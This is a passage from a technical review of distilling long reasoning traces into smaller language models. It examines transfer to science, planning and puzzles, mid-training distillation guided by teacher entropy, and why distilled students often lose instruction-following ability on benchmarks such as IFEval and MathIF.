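| HumanEval (writing code) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

Zhou and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that only SFT on long reasoning chains generalizes consistently to other reasoning tasks. The s1.1 model got worse on CRUX, and when another group trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by RL on math, its scores rose or stayed the same on all four non-math tests reported in the paper. Zhou and colleagues also credit RL in their abstract. Their comparison between the long and short versions of s1.1 is more convincing, because the questions were the same and the long version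 did better on all six tests.

LIMO improved most on logic puzzles, which include all the information needed to solve them. It gained 18 points on ZebraLogic and 5 on GPQA Diamond, where the model must already know the relevant physics and chemistry.

The short version of s1.1 lost almost 13 points on school science, which is hard to explain as forgetting after only 1,000 examples. Ren and colleagues' short write-ups instead raised their 14B student's score on MMLU-Pro. That student started as a base model, while Zhou and colleagues started from an instruct model that already had a working way of answering, which the rewritten solutions may have disrupted. Zhou and colleagues' model did give shorter school science responses after training, averaging 172 tokens, down from 254.

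Hu and colleagues' base model gained 25 points from distillation, but the instruct version of the same model scores 50.0% on GPQA here without any long traces. Ordinary instruction tuning might therefore have given much of the same improvement, although the two teams' tests weren't identical.

### Direct answers and reasoning at five sizes

The long-trace results so far in this section come from students with 32 billion parameters. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained smaller students, using Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every training question twice, once with long reasoning and once directly. At each size, one student learned from the reasoning and another from the direct answers. Some students trained on 1.3 million general questions and others on 300,000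 math questions.

The evaluation used twelve benchmarks in four groups: general multiple-choice, general open-ended, math multiple-choice and math open-ended. After training on general questions, 3-billion-parameter students that learned from reasoning matched or nearly matched 14-billion-parameter students that learned from direct answers. The exception was general multiple-choice questions, where the gains from reasoning were small and inconsistent.

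Training on math alone carried over to other tasks only in the larger students. Students trained on reasoning traces beat those trained on direct answers on math from about 1.5 billion parameters, on general multiple choice from 7 billion, and on general open-ended tasks only at 14 billion. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that larger students gain more outside math. But these results compare two trained students, so they don't show whether either one improved on its base model.

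Boizard and colleagues describe open-ended tasks as more sensitive to reasoning than multiple-choice ones, but their general benchmarks also differ in whether the model has to supply the facts. Two of the open-ended benchmarks, SQuAD and CoQA, provide a passage containing the answer, and the third, IFEval, needs almost no factual knowledge. The multiple-choice benchmarks test everyday science, common sense and miscellaneous knowledge without providing a passage. A student model that knows the relevant fact can often pick the right option immediately, and a long trace is unlikely to help if it doesn't. Reasoning improved scores on multiple-choice math, so the answer format can't be the only reason for the small gains on the general multiple-choice benchmarks.

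The scoring may also have penalized long traces less than Huan and colleagues' scoring did. A large language model read the end of each response and judged whether the answer was right, so it could find answers that came after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Even where reasoning helps, a larger student may be a better use of the same computing power. Reasoning took about 7 times as much computation as direct answers on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple choice. The revised version, *Scale or Reason?* (2025), extended the tests to 18 benchmarks and compared students using equal computation. Direct answers were usually the best choice or close to it. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only for students of at least 7 billion parameters. Using reasoning for 25% to 50% of the training examples, after starting with direct answers, gave most of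 the benefit with much less computation.

### Where the teacher is unsure

In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that in one setting, a teacher passes on reasoning far more effectively than facts. They studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which the model keeps predicting text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Their student was OLMo-2 1B, a fully open model with one billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 60 billion more, from sources including web pages, Wikipedia and math.

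Normally the student learns only from the token that actually comes next in the text. With distillation it also learns from the probabilities that a teacher gives to all the possible next tokens. If $x_n$ is the actual token, $h_n$ the text before it, $p_\theta$ the student's distribution and $q$ the teacher's, the loss at that token is

$$\mathcal{L}_n = -(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(x_n \mid h_n) + \alpha\, D\big(q(\cdot \mid h_n)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_n)\big)$$

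where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. The table gives average scores for a 7-billion-parameter instruct teacher, calculated from the published results where the study doesn't state them.

| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense | Open-ended factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only ($\alpha = 0$) | 26.1 | 41.3 | 30.3 |
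| Distillation ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 36.1 | 47.0 | 29.0 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 49.3 | 29.3 |

Distillation added 10 points on reasoning but left factual recall 1.3 points lower than training on the text alone. He and colleagues describe this as slower learning of facts, not necessarily forgetting. The recall gap is small and may not last. After both models went through the same instruction tuning and RL, their recall scores were almost equal (27.4% and 27.5%), and the distilled model was still 7 points ahead on reasoning.

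In this experiment, multiple-choice scores rose and open-ended recall scores fell, the reverse of what we would expect from Boizard and colleagues' distinction. The open-ended questions here are trivia without a passage, so the student has to answer from memory. Whether a question is open-ended is therefore a poor guide to whether distillation will help, because some open-ended questions supply the facts and others require the student to recall them.

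The team traces the slower learning to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measure by entropy:

$$H_n = -\sum_v q(v \mid h_n)\log q(v \mid h_n)$$

Entropy is low when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token, as a good teacher will after "4 × 9 =". It is high when the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, such as the dozens of names that might follow "The 2010 award went to". The team found lower entropy on math and instruction-following text than on ordinary web text. The teacher's most probable token was also more often correct where its entropy was low.

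By the start of mid-training, the student had already learned most of the facts that the teacher predicted with confidence. The team sorted trivia questions into five groups by the teacher's entropy. The student answered 67% of the questions correctly in the lowest-entropy group but only 5% in the highest-entropy group, so most of the facts it still had to learn were those the teacher was worst at teaching.

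We can see the effect on a single token by working out how strongly the loss pushes up the student's score for the correct answer. Let $s$ be the student's probability for that token and $t$ the teacher's. Training on the text alone gives a push of $1-s$, while distillation gives

$$(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha(t-s) = 1 - s - \alpha(1-t)$$

Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.95, the push is 0.965, about 97% of the push from the text alone. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the push is 0.50, about half the push from the text alone. He and colleagues measured a similar reduction, to about half, for the facts the teacher was least certain about.

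The proposed remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest and trains on the text alone for the rest. It gave the best reasoning score and recovered a little of the lost recall. Using the teacher on the math and instruction-following documents instead lowered reasoning by 7.2 points and recall by 1.3. The teacher's certainty about each token was therefore a better guide to when it would help than the subject of the document.

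In mid-training, the text comes from an existing collection, and the teacher's probabilities show the student how uncertain the teacher is. But in SFT on a teacher's traces, the student trains only on the tokens the teacher chose. If the teacher gives one chemist's name a probability of 0.3 and another's 0.25, it may write the first name, and the loss then treats that name as correct. Checking the final answer removes many traces with bad arithmetic, but it can miss a false fact that doesn't affect the result.

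Math traces also contain few facts about other subjects, so slower learning of facts is unlikely to explain why recall falls after training on them. On-policy distillation is closer to He and colleagues' setting because both use the teacher's probabilities.

A direct test would ask the student each science question with and without the necessary facts in the prompt, both before and after training on math traces. If the traces improve reasoning but missing knowledge limits the student, the gain from training should be larger when the prompt supplies the facts.

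## From math and code traces to planning: Phi-4-reasoning

A planning problem usually states all the facts needed to solve it. A meeting-scheduling problem gives the times each person is free, and a delivery problem gives the distances, so neither requires recalling facts about the world. If reasoning traces teach methods more than facts, student models should improve a lot at planning.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, is the best-known case. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter instruct model, on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. The traces mostly covered math, science and coding. A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had a short round of RL after the fine-tuning. The two are easy to confuse because several of the headline gains belong to the second model.

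### Choosing the problems

The team gathered questions from websites, existing datasets and licensed collections, then kept those it considered "teachable", meaning at the edge of what Phi-4 could do. Many questions had no verified answer. For these, the team treated a strong model's most common answer as correct and checked how often answers from a weaker model, such as Phi-4 itself, matched it. The team considered a question worth keeping if they rarely did. It also used other language models to rate how many steps each question needed, and favoured problems that needed many steps over factual recall.

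The team also rewrote some questions, turning programming exercises into word problems and proofs into questions with short answers. One printed example contains an error. The original problem was to prove that a triangle's sides AB and BC are equal, but the rewritten question gives their lengths as 13 and 10, so no such triangle exists.

The final training set had 1.4 million prompt-response pairs, totaling 8.3 billion tokens. Training covered 16 billion tokens in about 16,000 updates, and the team reports more than two passes over the reasoning data. The RL stage had only 90 updates, on about 6,000 math problems.

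### Scores on planning and spatial tasks

In the calendar benchmark, BA-Calendar, the task is to find a meeting time that suits everyone. In one published example, ten people need a 90-minute meeting with a 10-minute buffer on each side. Their free hours overlap on Monday from 14:00 to 16:00, and the SFT model correctly proposes 14:10 to 15:40. In 3SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each with three alternatives. In the travelling-salesman problem (TSP), it is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The other two benchmarks consist of questions about mazes and maps described in text. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

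| Task | Phi-4 | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Llama-70B distilled from R1 | o3-mini (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar planning | 16.0 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 62.0 |
| 3SAT | 17.1 | 78.0 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 96.1 |
| TSP | 8.2 | 37.5 | 42.6 | 32.4 | 56.4 |
| Maze | 51.4 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 45.2 | 80.0 |
| SpatialMap | 61.3 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 77.4 |

SFT alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The gains on the first three tasks are too large to be luck, since each benchmark has at least 800 problems. Greater consistency doesn't fully explain them either. Even if Phi-4 gets credit for every problem it solves at least once in five tries, it reaches only 41.8% on calendar planning and 37.5% on 3SAT, far below the SFT model's average on a single try.

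Part of the rise may still come from answer format, as it probably did on the planning test ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The models also had different output limits, 4,096 tokens per answer for Phi-4 and 32,768 for the SFT model.

Maze scores rose by less than 4 points, but the share of maze questions solved at least once in five tries fell from 78.4% to 76.0%. These questions are multiple choice, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

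RL on math raised the AIME 2025 score from 63.1% to 78.0% but did little for planning. The score rose 5 points on TSP and fell 7 points on 3SAT, where the share of problems solved at least once in five tries dropped from 94.4% to 78.9%. The RL model's answers were about one and a half times as long across tasks, so more of them may have reached the length limit. The model may also try fewer different approaches after RL.

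An average also hides how unreliable a single answer is. The SFT model solved 86.5% of the calendar problems at least once in five tries, compared with 67.7% on an average try. It must therefore have succeeded in some tries and failed in others on at least 23% of the problems. Abdin and colleagues also found that every model's accuracy dropped as the TSP and calendar problems got harder. Each score in the table therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems.

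### Was planning out of domain?

The team calls these tasks "nominally out-of-domain" because it did not aim to train planning. Microsoft's article about the models goes further and describes reasoning as a transferable "meta-skill" that a model can learn through SFT alone.

However, a skill can appear in the training data without being targeted. The team screened its training set for overlap with a long list of benchmarks, but that list included none of the five in the table above. The 3SAT and TSP benchmarks were new, so exact copies are unlikely, but both problems are textbook topics in computer science. Programming exercises also often ask for short routes or overlapping time slots, and rewriting them as word problems could have produced problems similar to the calendar task. The training mixture also contained logic puzzles, which, like 3SAT, ask for a solution that meets many conditions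 at once.

The teacher may also have supplied some of the skill, since o3-mini could have been trained on planning and passed on its habits through traces about other subjects. Imitation doesn't fully explain the calendar result, because the student outscored its teacher there. But o3-mini's score looks odd because it rose only from 62.0% to 67.0% with five tries. The model therefore failed mostly on the same problems each time, perhaps because it misread a rule or broke the answer format.

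The scores are therefore good evidence that reasoning transfers to tasks the team wasn't aiming at, but weaker evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar kinds of problems. A stricter test would be to remove every scheduling, routing and satisfiability problem from the 1.4 million prompts and retrain the model.

### Why instruction following rose

Phi-4-reasoning also improved on most general benchmarks, including IFEval, on which many distilled models got worse.

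| Benchmark | Phi-4 | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| FlenQA (reasoning over long texts) | 82.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| ArenaHard (chat requests) | 68.1 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| HumanEvalPlus (writing code) | 83.5 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.5 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal tests) | 58.2 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Kitab recall, with reference text | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
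| Kitab recall, from memory | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

Kitab comes close to the test proposed at the end of the previous section, because it includes the same kind of question with and without the relevant facts. A typical request is for all the books Isabel Allende wrote between 2000 and 2010. Given reference text, the SFT model found more of the right books than Phi-4. From memory it found fewer, but a larger share of the books it named were correct (23.2%, compared with 19.3% for Phi-4). It seems to have become better at using the facts it is given and more cautious about recalling facts from memory.

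One of several possible explanations for the IFEval result is that Phi-4 had plenty of room to improve, unlike the instruct models that started near 80% in Huan and colleagues' audit. Phi-4 was already an instruct model, but it wasn't especially good at following instructions. It scored 62.3%, far below GPT-4o's 81.8% in the same comparison and close to the 64.2% that Ren and colleagues measured for Qwen3-14B before any instruction tuning.

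The prompts were also more varied than in the math-only experiments. They included general question-and-answer prompts, and the final mixture contained some general-domain data. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that IFEval scores improved "without explicit training on non-reasoning tasks".

Safety data could have helped too. The team generated it by giving o3-mini detailed guidelines on topics such as disclaimers and confidentiality, then deleted the guidelines from the prompts before training. The student was therefore trained on many responses that followed written rules. Even so, an automated safety evaluation found a minor regression from Phi-4. On ToxiGen, which tests the detection of hateful text, the SFT model recognised more of the toxic statements (86.7%, up from 72.6%) but fewer of the neutral ones (84.7%, down from 90.0%).

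Length of training may also matter. Ren and colleagues' student needed about four passes to regain its IFEval score, but Phi-4-reasoning had 25 times as many updates as their full run, so any early dip had much longer to disappear. Phi-4-reasoning's average response also got slightly shorter during SFT. Finally, o3-mini, which scores 91.5% on IFEval, wrote the answers that followed the traces. Ren and colleagues' student improved on IFEval when trained on short write-ups alone, so good final answers may have helped Phi-4-reasoning too.

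Abdin and colleagues tested only some of these ingredients and judged their trial runs mainly by AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, with LiveCodeBench for programming. A Phi-4 checkpoint from before instruction tuning learned to reason roughly as well as the instruction-tuned model but did slightly worse on safety. Adding the rewritten math problems raised AIME scores by 3 to 10 points. Training at higher learning rates fitted the traces more closely but stopped improving scores on other tests, or lowered them. The team also tried adding safety data in its last step. None of these trials isolates what raised IFEval or the planning scores.

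### Inside the model on the travelling-salesman problem

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for steps that Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning use across different tasks. They recorded the models' internal activations at one layer on TSP, 3SAT, AIME and graph problems, and sorted them into 50 clusters. Then they read the text around each cluster's tokens to see what the model was doing. One cluster was associated with checking and correcting, and another with the nearest-neighbour rule, which builds a route by always going to the closest unvisited city.

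On TSP, Phi-4 either tried to search through all the routes or guessed one and stopped. The fine-tuned model's answers were much more alike. It used the nearest-neighbour rule more often, and its answers contained more verification, reminders of the instructions and planning of the final answer.

To test whether a cluster causes the behaviour it goes with, the team extracted a vector $v$ for it and added the vector to the model's activations $h$ during a response:

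$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The nearest-neighbour vector increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes in Phi-4's answers by up to 56%, and a vector for generating routes increased the number of different routes by up to 144%. These are the largest effects across all the layers and strengths tried, so typical effects are smaller.

The most relevant test of transfer used vectors from AIME solutions. When the team added them to Phi-4 as it worked on TSP, Phi-4 tried more routes and used the nearest-neighbour rule more, as Phi-4-reasoning does. Math and route planning therefore seem to share some internal steps. But Phi-4 produced this behaviour without fine-tuning, so it already had the steps, and distillation may have taught it mainly when to use them.

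These tests count behaviours such as comparisons and new routes, but they don't measure whether the final route is shorter. Lippl and colleagues disclose that one of the paper's authors works at Microsoft and two others were interns there.

### From puzzles back to math

If planning and math share steps, training on puzzles should help with math. Ren and colleagues' Countdown result suggested that it does, but Countdown involves arithmetic. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, instead used four logic puzzles, including Bridges, in which the player links islands according to set rules. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on correct puzzle traces from a DeepSeek model, with no math problems.

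After the puzzle training, the share of 100 hard olympiad problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23%. A classifier labelled the steps in each math response. Before the training, a response contained an average of 0.1 checks and almost no tentative hypotheses or backtracking. Afterwards, it contained an average of 4.0 checks, 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 instances of backtracking.

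Seven extra problems out of 100 is a modest gain. Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already knew a lot of math from its earlier training so that any improvement would come from better use of existing knowledge. The model's habits changed more clearly than its score, but this doesn't prove that the habits caused the gain.

In the next stage, RL on the same puzzles cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, yet the share of olympiad problems solved rose to 29%. The model was now carrying out longer runs of calculation and checking. When the team added a reward for unusual correct solutions, hypotheses and backtracking partly returned and the share reached 36%. Persisting with one approach and switching to another both seem to help, and ordinary RL favours persisting. A similar shift might explain why Phi-4-reasoning did worse on 3SAT after RL on math, though nobody has labelled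 its answers for these behaviours.

### Against a classical planner

A valid plan must obey every rule at every step, and conventional planning software guarantees that it does. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine language models with one such program, Fast Downward, on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The problems cover stacking blocks, running elevators, mixing drinks, pointing satellites and tidying a house. Each problem is written in a formal language and lists the available actions, what must be true before each action, and what the action changes.

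The best language models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, solved 63.4% of the problems. Fast Downward failed on only two of the household problems. One of the nine language models was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 55.9% of the actions in its plans could be carried out. For the much larger Llama 405B Instruct, which had no reasoning training, the figure was 13.9%. The two Llamas differ in too many ways for this to measure the effect of distillation. A higher share of executable actions also doesn't necessarily mean more problems solved, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had a share of only 51.1%.

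All nine models did poorly on planning problems about drinks and household tidying, and better on those about blocks and elevators. The problems date from 2000 to 2014, and Goebel and Zips suspect that some models were trained on solutions to them, especially for the elevator problems, where even models without reasoning training did well.

Small students' scores are weak evidence of the limits of language models in general. In Microsoft's tests, larger models were already well ahead in early 2025. o3-mini answered 80.0% of the maze questions, compared with 55.1% for its student, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 88.5% of the calendar problems. Developers have since released several stronger generations, so the 63.4% is also out of date as a measure of frontier models. Newly written problems would measure current models better, because the solutions could not have been in their training data.

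## Following instructions after reasoning distillation

Tests of instruction following attach constraints on format, length, language or wording to a request, and a program checks whether the reply meets them. A reply that breaks one constraint fails, just as a plan fails if one step breaks a rule. IFEval, the most common of these tests, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each.

A correct solution can easily fail. Suppose a user asks how to make 30 from the numbers 4, 6 and 9, and adds that the reply must contain no commas and must end with "Any other questions?" A model replies "4 × 9 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30. Any other questions?" The arithmetic and the ending are right, but the comma after 36 breaks a rule. If the request has $n$ constraints and $c_i$ is 1 when the reply meets constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise, there are two natural scores:

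$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{hard} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The reply above gets a soft score of ½ and a hard score of 0. IFEval has similar scores, called instruction-level and prompt-level, and each has a strict and a loose version. Small formatting slips don't count against a reply in the loose version. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, but most studies report just one. Their numbers are hard to compare because the same model can score differently on each measure. In *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B scores 87.8% at the instruction level and 81.3% at the prompt level.

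### MathIF

IFEval's requests are mostly everyday writing tasks, so a student trained on math might do badly because the tasks are unfamiliar. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., May 2025) introduced MathIF, which attaches constraints to math problems instead. MathIF uses 15 constraints that a program can check, along with 30 pairs and 15 triples of them. Its 420 problems range from grade-school word problems to AIME and are split equally among those with one, two and three constraints.

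The team tested 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard score of 50.7%, meaning it met all the constraints on that share of the problems. DeepSeek's six distilled students ranged from 17.1% (1.5B) to 42.6% (32B). Hard scores tend to fall as constraints are added, even if the model follows each one equally well. Qwen3-14B met the constraint on 64% of the problems that had only one. On problems with three, it met 77% of the individual constraints but met all three on only 48% of the problems.

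The constraints also made the models worse at math. DeepSeek's students solved 19% to 40% fewer problems when the prompt included constraints, while Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which were trained with RL, solved only 3% to 4% fewer. However, s1-32B, another model trained only by SFT, also solved just 3% fewer.

To measure the effect of distillation itself, the team fine-tuned four base models on about 18,000 correct math traces from QwQ-32B. The table gives percentages before and after training.

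| Student | MathIF, hard | MathIF, soft | Average on five math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 → 7.9 | 27.3 → 22.7 | 1.2 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 → 7.9 | 33.1 → 21.0 | 13.6 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 → 7.9 | 23.3 → 21.0 | 18.9 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 → 8.1 | 23.5 → 22.1 | 20.7 → 29.1 |

All four models got worse at following instructions, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop, from 67 of 420 problems to 33, is clearly too large to be chance. The other three dropped by six to nine problems. All four ended at 33 or 34, which looks like a floor, since a reply that ignores the constraints will still meet some of them by accident.

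Base models have little instruction-following ability to lose, so Fu and colleagues also compared three released reasoning models with the instruct models they came from. On IFEval's strict prompt-level score, DeepSeek's Llama-70B student scored 78.7%, while its instruct model scored 90.4%. The other two, s1-32B and OlympicCoder-32B, each scored about 23 points below theirs. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o-mini judges the replies, all three scored 9 to 13 points below their instruct models.

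### Long traces and a reminder

Fu and colleagues suspected that long traces caused the failures. They sorted the responses of three models by trace length and found that responses with longer traces broke more constraints. However, harder problems also need longer traces, and Qwen3-32B met all the constraints on 73% of the grade-school problems but only 18% of the AIME ones. The 16,384-token cap may also have cut off some of the longest responses.

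A second test held the problems fixed. Whenever DeepSeek's 1.5B student was about to end its trace on a grade-school problem, the team added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its soft score fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. Difficulty can't explain this drop, but being forced to continue after finishing may also confuse the model. RL on math also left most models slightly worse at following instructions, and the decline was larger when training allowed longer responses.

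If the problem is the distance between the instruction and the answer, repeating the instruction should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of the trace, then repeated the constraints. Qwen3-32B's hard score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For DeepSeek's 1.5B student, the hard score rose from 17.1% to 21.7% and accuracy fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an RL model, gained less than a point on the soft score and lost 22 points in accuracy. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B.

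The gains support the distance explanation, but a reminder also adds emphasis. Repeating the constraints at the start of the prompt would help separate the two effects, because it adds emphasis without shortening the distance.

### Reasoning without any new training

Also in May 2025, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Thinking Fails* whether reasoning can harm instruction following without any further training. They had models answer each request directly, then again with a prompt to think through the constraints first. The parameters were the same both times, so the model can't have forgotten anything in between. Besides IFEval, they used ComplexBench, which has 1,150 requests with constraints that depend on one another. If a reply fails one constraint, it also fails any that depend on it.

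Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. The losses varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest lost very little, so the larger losses may not apply to current frontier models.

The team read all the IFEval cases and more than a thousand from ComplexBench. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content carefully but ignored a simple rule such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. In one case, the user wanted a hotel advertisement without commas and told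 the model to repeat the request first. After reasoning, the model also copied the instruction to repeat it, which contained a comma.

To look for a cause inside the models, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Let $C$ be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints and $A$ the set of positions in the answer. If $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at position $t$, the average attention to the constraints is

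$$\bar\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

This average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. Some drop is inevitable because the weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over 300 tokens, each would get 1/300, and after a trace of 600 more tokens, each would get 1/900. The more informative finding is that the drop was larger when reasoning had made the reply worse. The published comparisons of this kind come from two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

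The length of the reasoning made little difference. Across models, the correlation between trace length and the effect of reasoning on IFEval ranged from −0.18 to +0.15. DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students had the two most negative values. The MathIF results would suggest a negative correlation, but a correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

The team tried four remedies. The first adds worked examples to the prompt, and the second has the model check and revise its own answer. In the third, the model decides whether to reason, and in the fourth, a separately trained classifier decides. The table gives IFEval scores for four of the models.

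| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Worked examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

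Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, although each model needs its own classifier. But on IFEval, 10 of the 13 models with published scores did better without reasoning than with the classifier. Self-checking looks more useful for simple requests, since it raised seven of those models above their scores without reasoning. However, it requires a second pass and made most models worse on ComplexBench.

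### Distance, overwriting or scoring

A distilled student may break instructions because they are too far from its answer in the context, or because training overwrote its tendency to follow them. It may also follow them in its answer but still fail the test because of how the test handles the reasoning trace.

*When Thinking Fails* describes a correct answer that was scored as a failure. The task was to write a haiku about a yacht, in Italian only, with at least four n's and no commas. After reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a haiku that met all three constraints, but it failed the comma check because the reasoning above the poem contained commas. Differences in testing may also explain why DeepSeek's 7B student scored 30.9% on IFEval in that paper and 46.3% in Huan and colleagues' audit.

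Length limits also cause problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, warns against reusing limits from tests of ordinary models. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) separately counts responses that are cut off at 32,000 tokens before closing the trace. The program that Ren and colleagues used removes a trace only if the response closes it, so it presumably checks an unfinished trace as if it were the answer.

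Counting the trace as part of the answer can't explain all the losses. Even when finished traces were deleted before scoring, Ren and colleagues' student models scored 3 to 7 points lower on IFEval after training on full traces than after training on the write-ups alone. The two training sets differ only in the traces, so training on the traces must cause the gap, although unfinished responses could still account for part of it.

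Overwriting is the most plausible explanation for students that got worse without learning to write long traces, such as Huan and colleagues' short-answer student and Ren and colleagues' students trained on human solutions. Neither distance nor a stray trace explains those losses well. But Ren and colleagues' 14B student recovered with longer training on traces, which counts against overwriting.

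Distance and overwriting don't explain every failure. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes an IFEval case in which a model listed the constraints in its trace, checked its work against them and wrongly concluded that it had met them all. The model had clearly not forgotten to look for constraints, and it had restated them after the original request, closer to its answer.

Distance and overwriting may also work together. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) found that SFT on math traces can make a model worse at using text from far back. The paper studied hybrid models, which keep full attention in only a few layers and use a compressed memory that needs less computation in the rest. On a test of retrieving a fact hidden in 256,000 tokens of text, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4% after training on traces. Ordinary instruction tuning raised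 it to 78.4%.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by assuming that each step of a trace depends only on the step before it. Under that and some further assumptions, they prove that the average training signal on attention between two tokens $\tau$ places apart satisfies

$$g(\tau) \le C e^{-\tau/W}$$

where $C$ and $W$ are constants. Training then mostly adjusts how the model attends to nearby tokens. To test this, the team restored the old values of the weights that determine where the full-attention layers look and kept everything else from the new training. On a harder retrieval test, accuracy had dropped from 52.0% to 22.8%, and this brought it back to 42.6%. The model's MATH-500 score fell by only about 2 points.

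That is good evidence that the training had changed which parts of the context the model attends to, but it may have little to do with IFEval. Few reasoning traces come near 256,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the same model improved on both retrieval tests after training on traces, although another hybrid model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, got worse. The team reports IFEval scores only for the models that had ordinary instruction tuning.

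Scoring therefore probably explains the most extreme results, such as Qwen3-14B's IFEval score halving when its thinking mode is on. Reasoning before the answer also seems to do some harm, since a reminder or a second check can undo part of it. Overwriting is harder to confirm, because few experiments measure the same model before and after training with the trace removed.

### Protecting instruction following during training

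If training overwrites the habit of following instructions, mixing ordinary instruction data with the traces should help preserve it. The evidence for this is indirect. DeepSeek built its two smallest students from the same Qwen2.5-Math models that Fu and colleagues trained, but its data included about 178,000 general samples. DeepSeek's students have hard scores of 17.1% and 26.4% on MathIF, compared with 9.3% and 9.8% for the base models. Training on math traces alone lowered both base scores to about 8%. DeepSeek also used a different teacher and more than forty times as many samples, so the general data may explain only part of the difference. Similarly, Phi-4-reasoning's varied training mixture may explain only part of its 21-point gain on IFEval.

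The order of training may also matter. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares training on a mix of long-trace data and math solutions without long traces to training on the two in turn. The model that trained on the long traces last did worse on the earlier problems, and later RL didn't repair the loss. Instruction following might weaken in the same way if the instruction data came first. Putting that data last is risky too, because ordinary instruction tuning can quickly stop a reasoning model from writing traces at all, according to *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026). A small, carefully chosen set of instruction data may not be enough either. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected subsets did well on other benchmarks, but the full dataset was better for IFEval.

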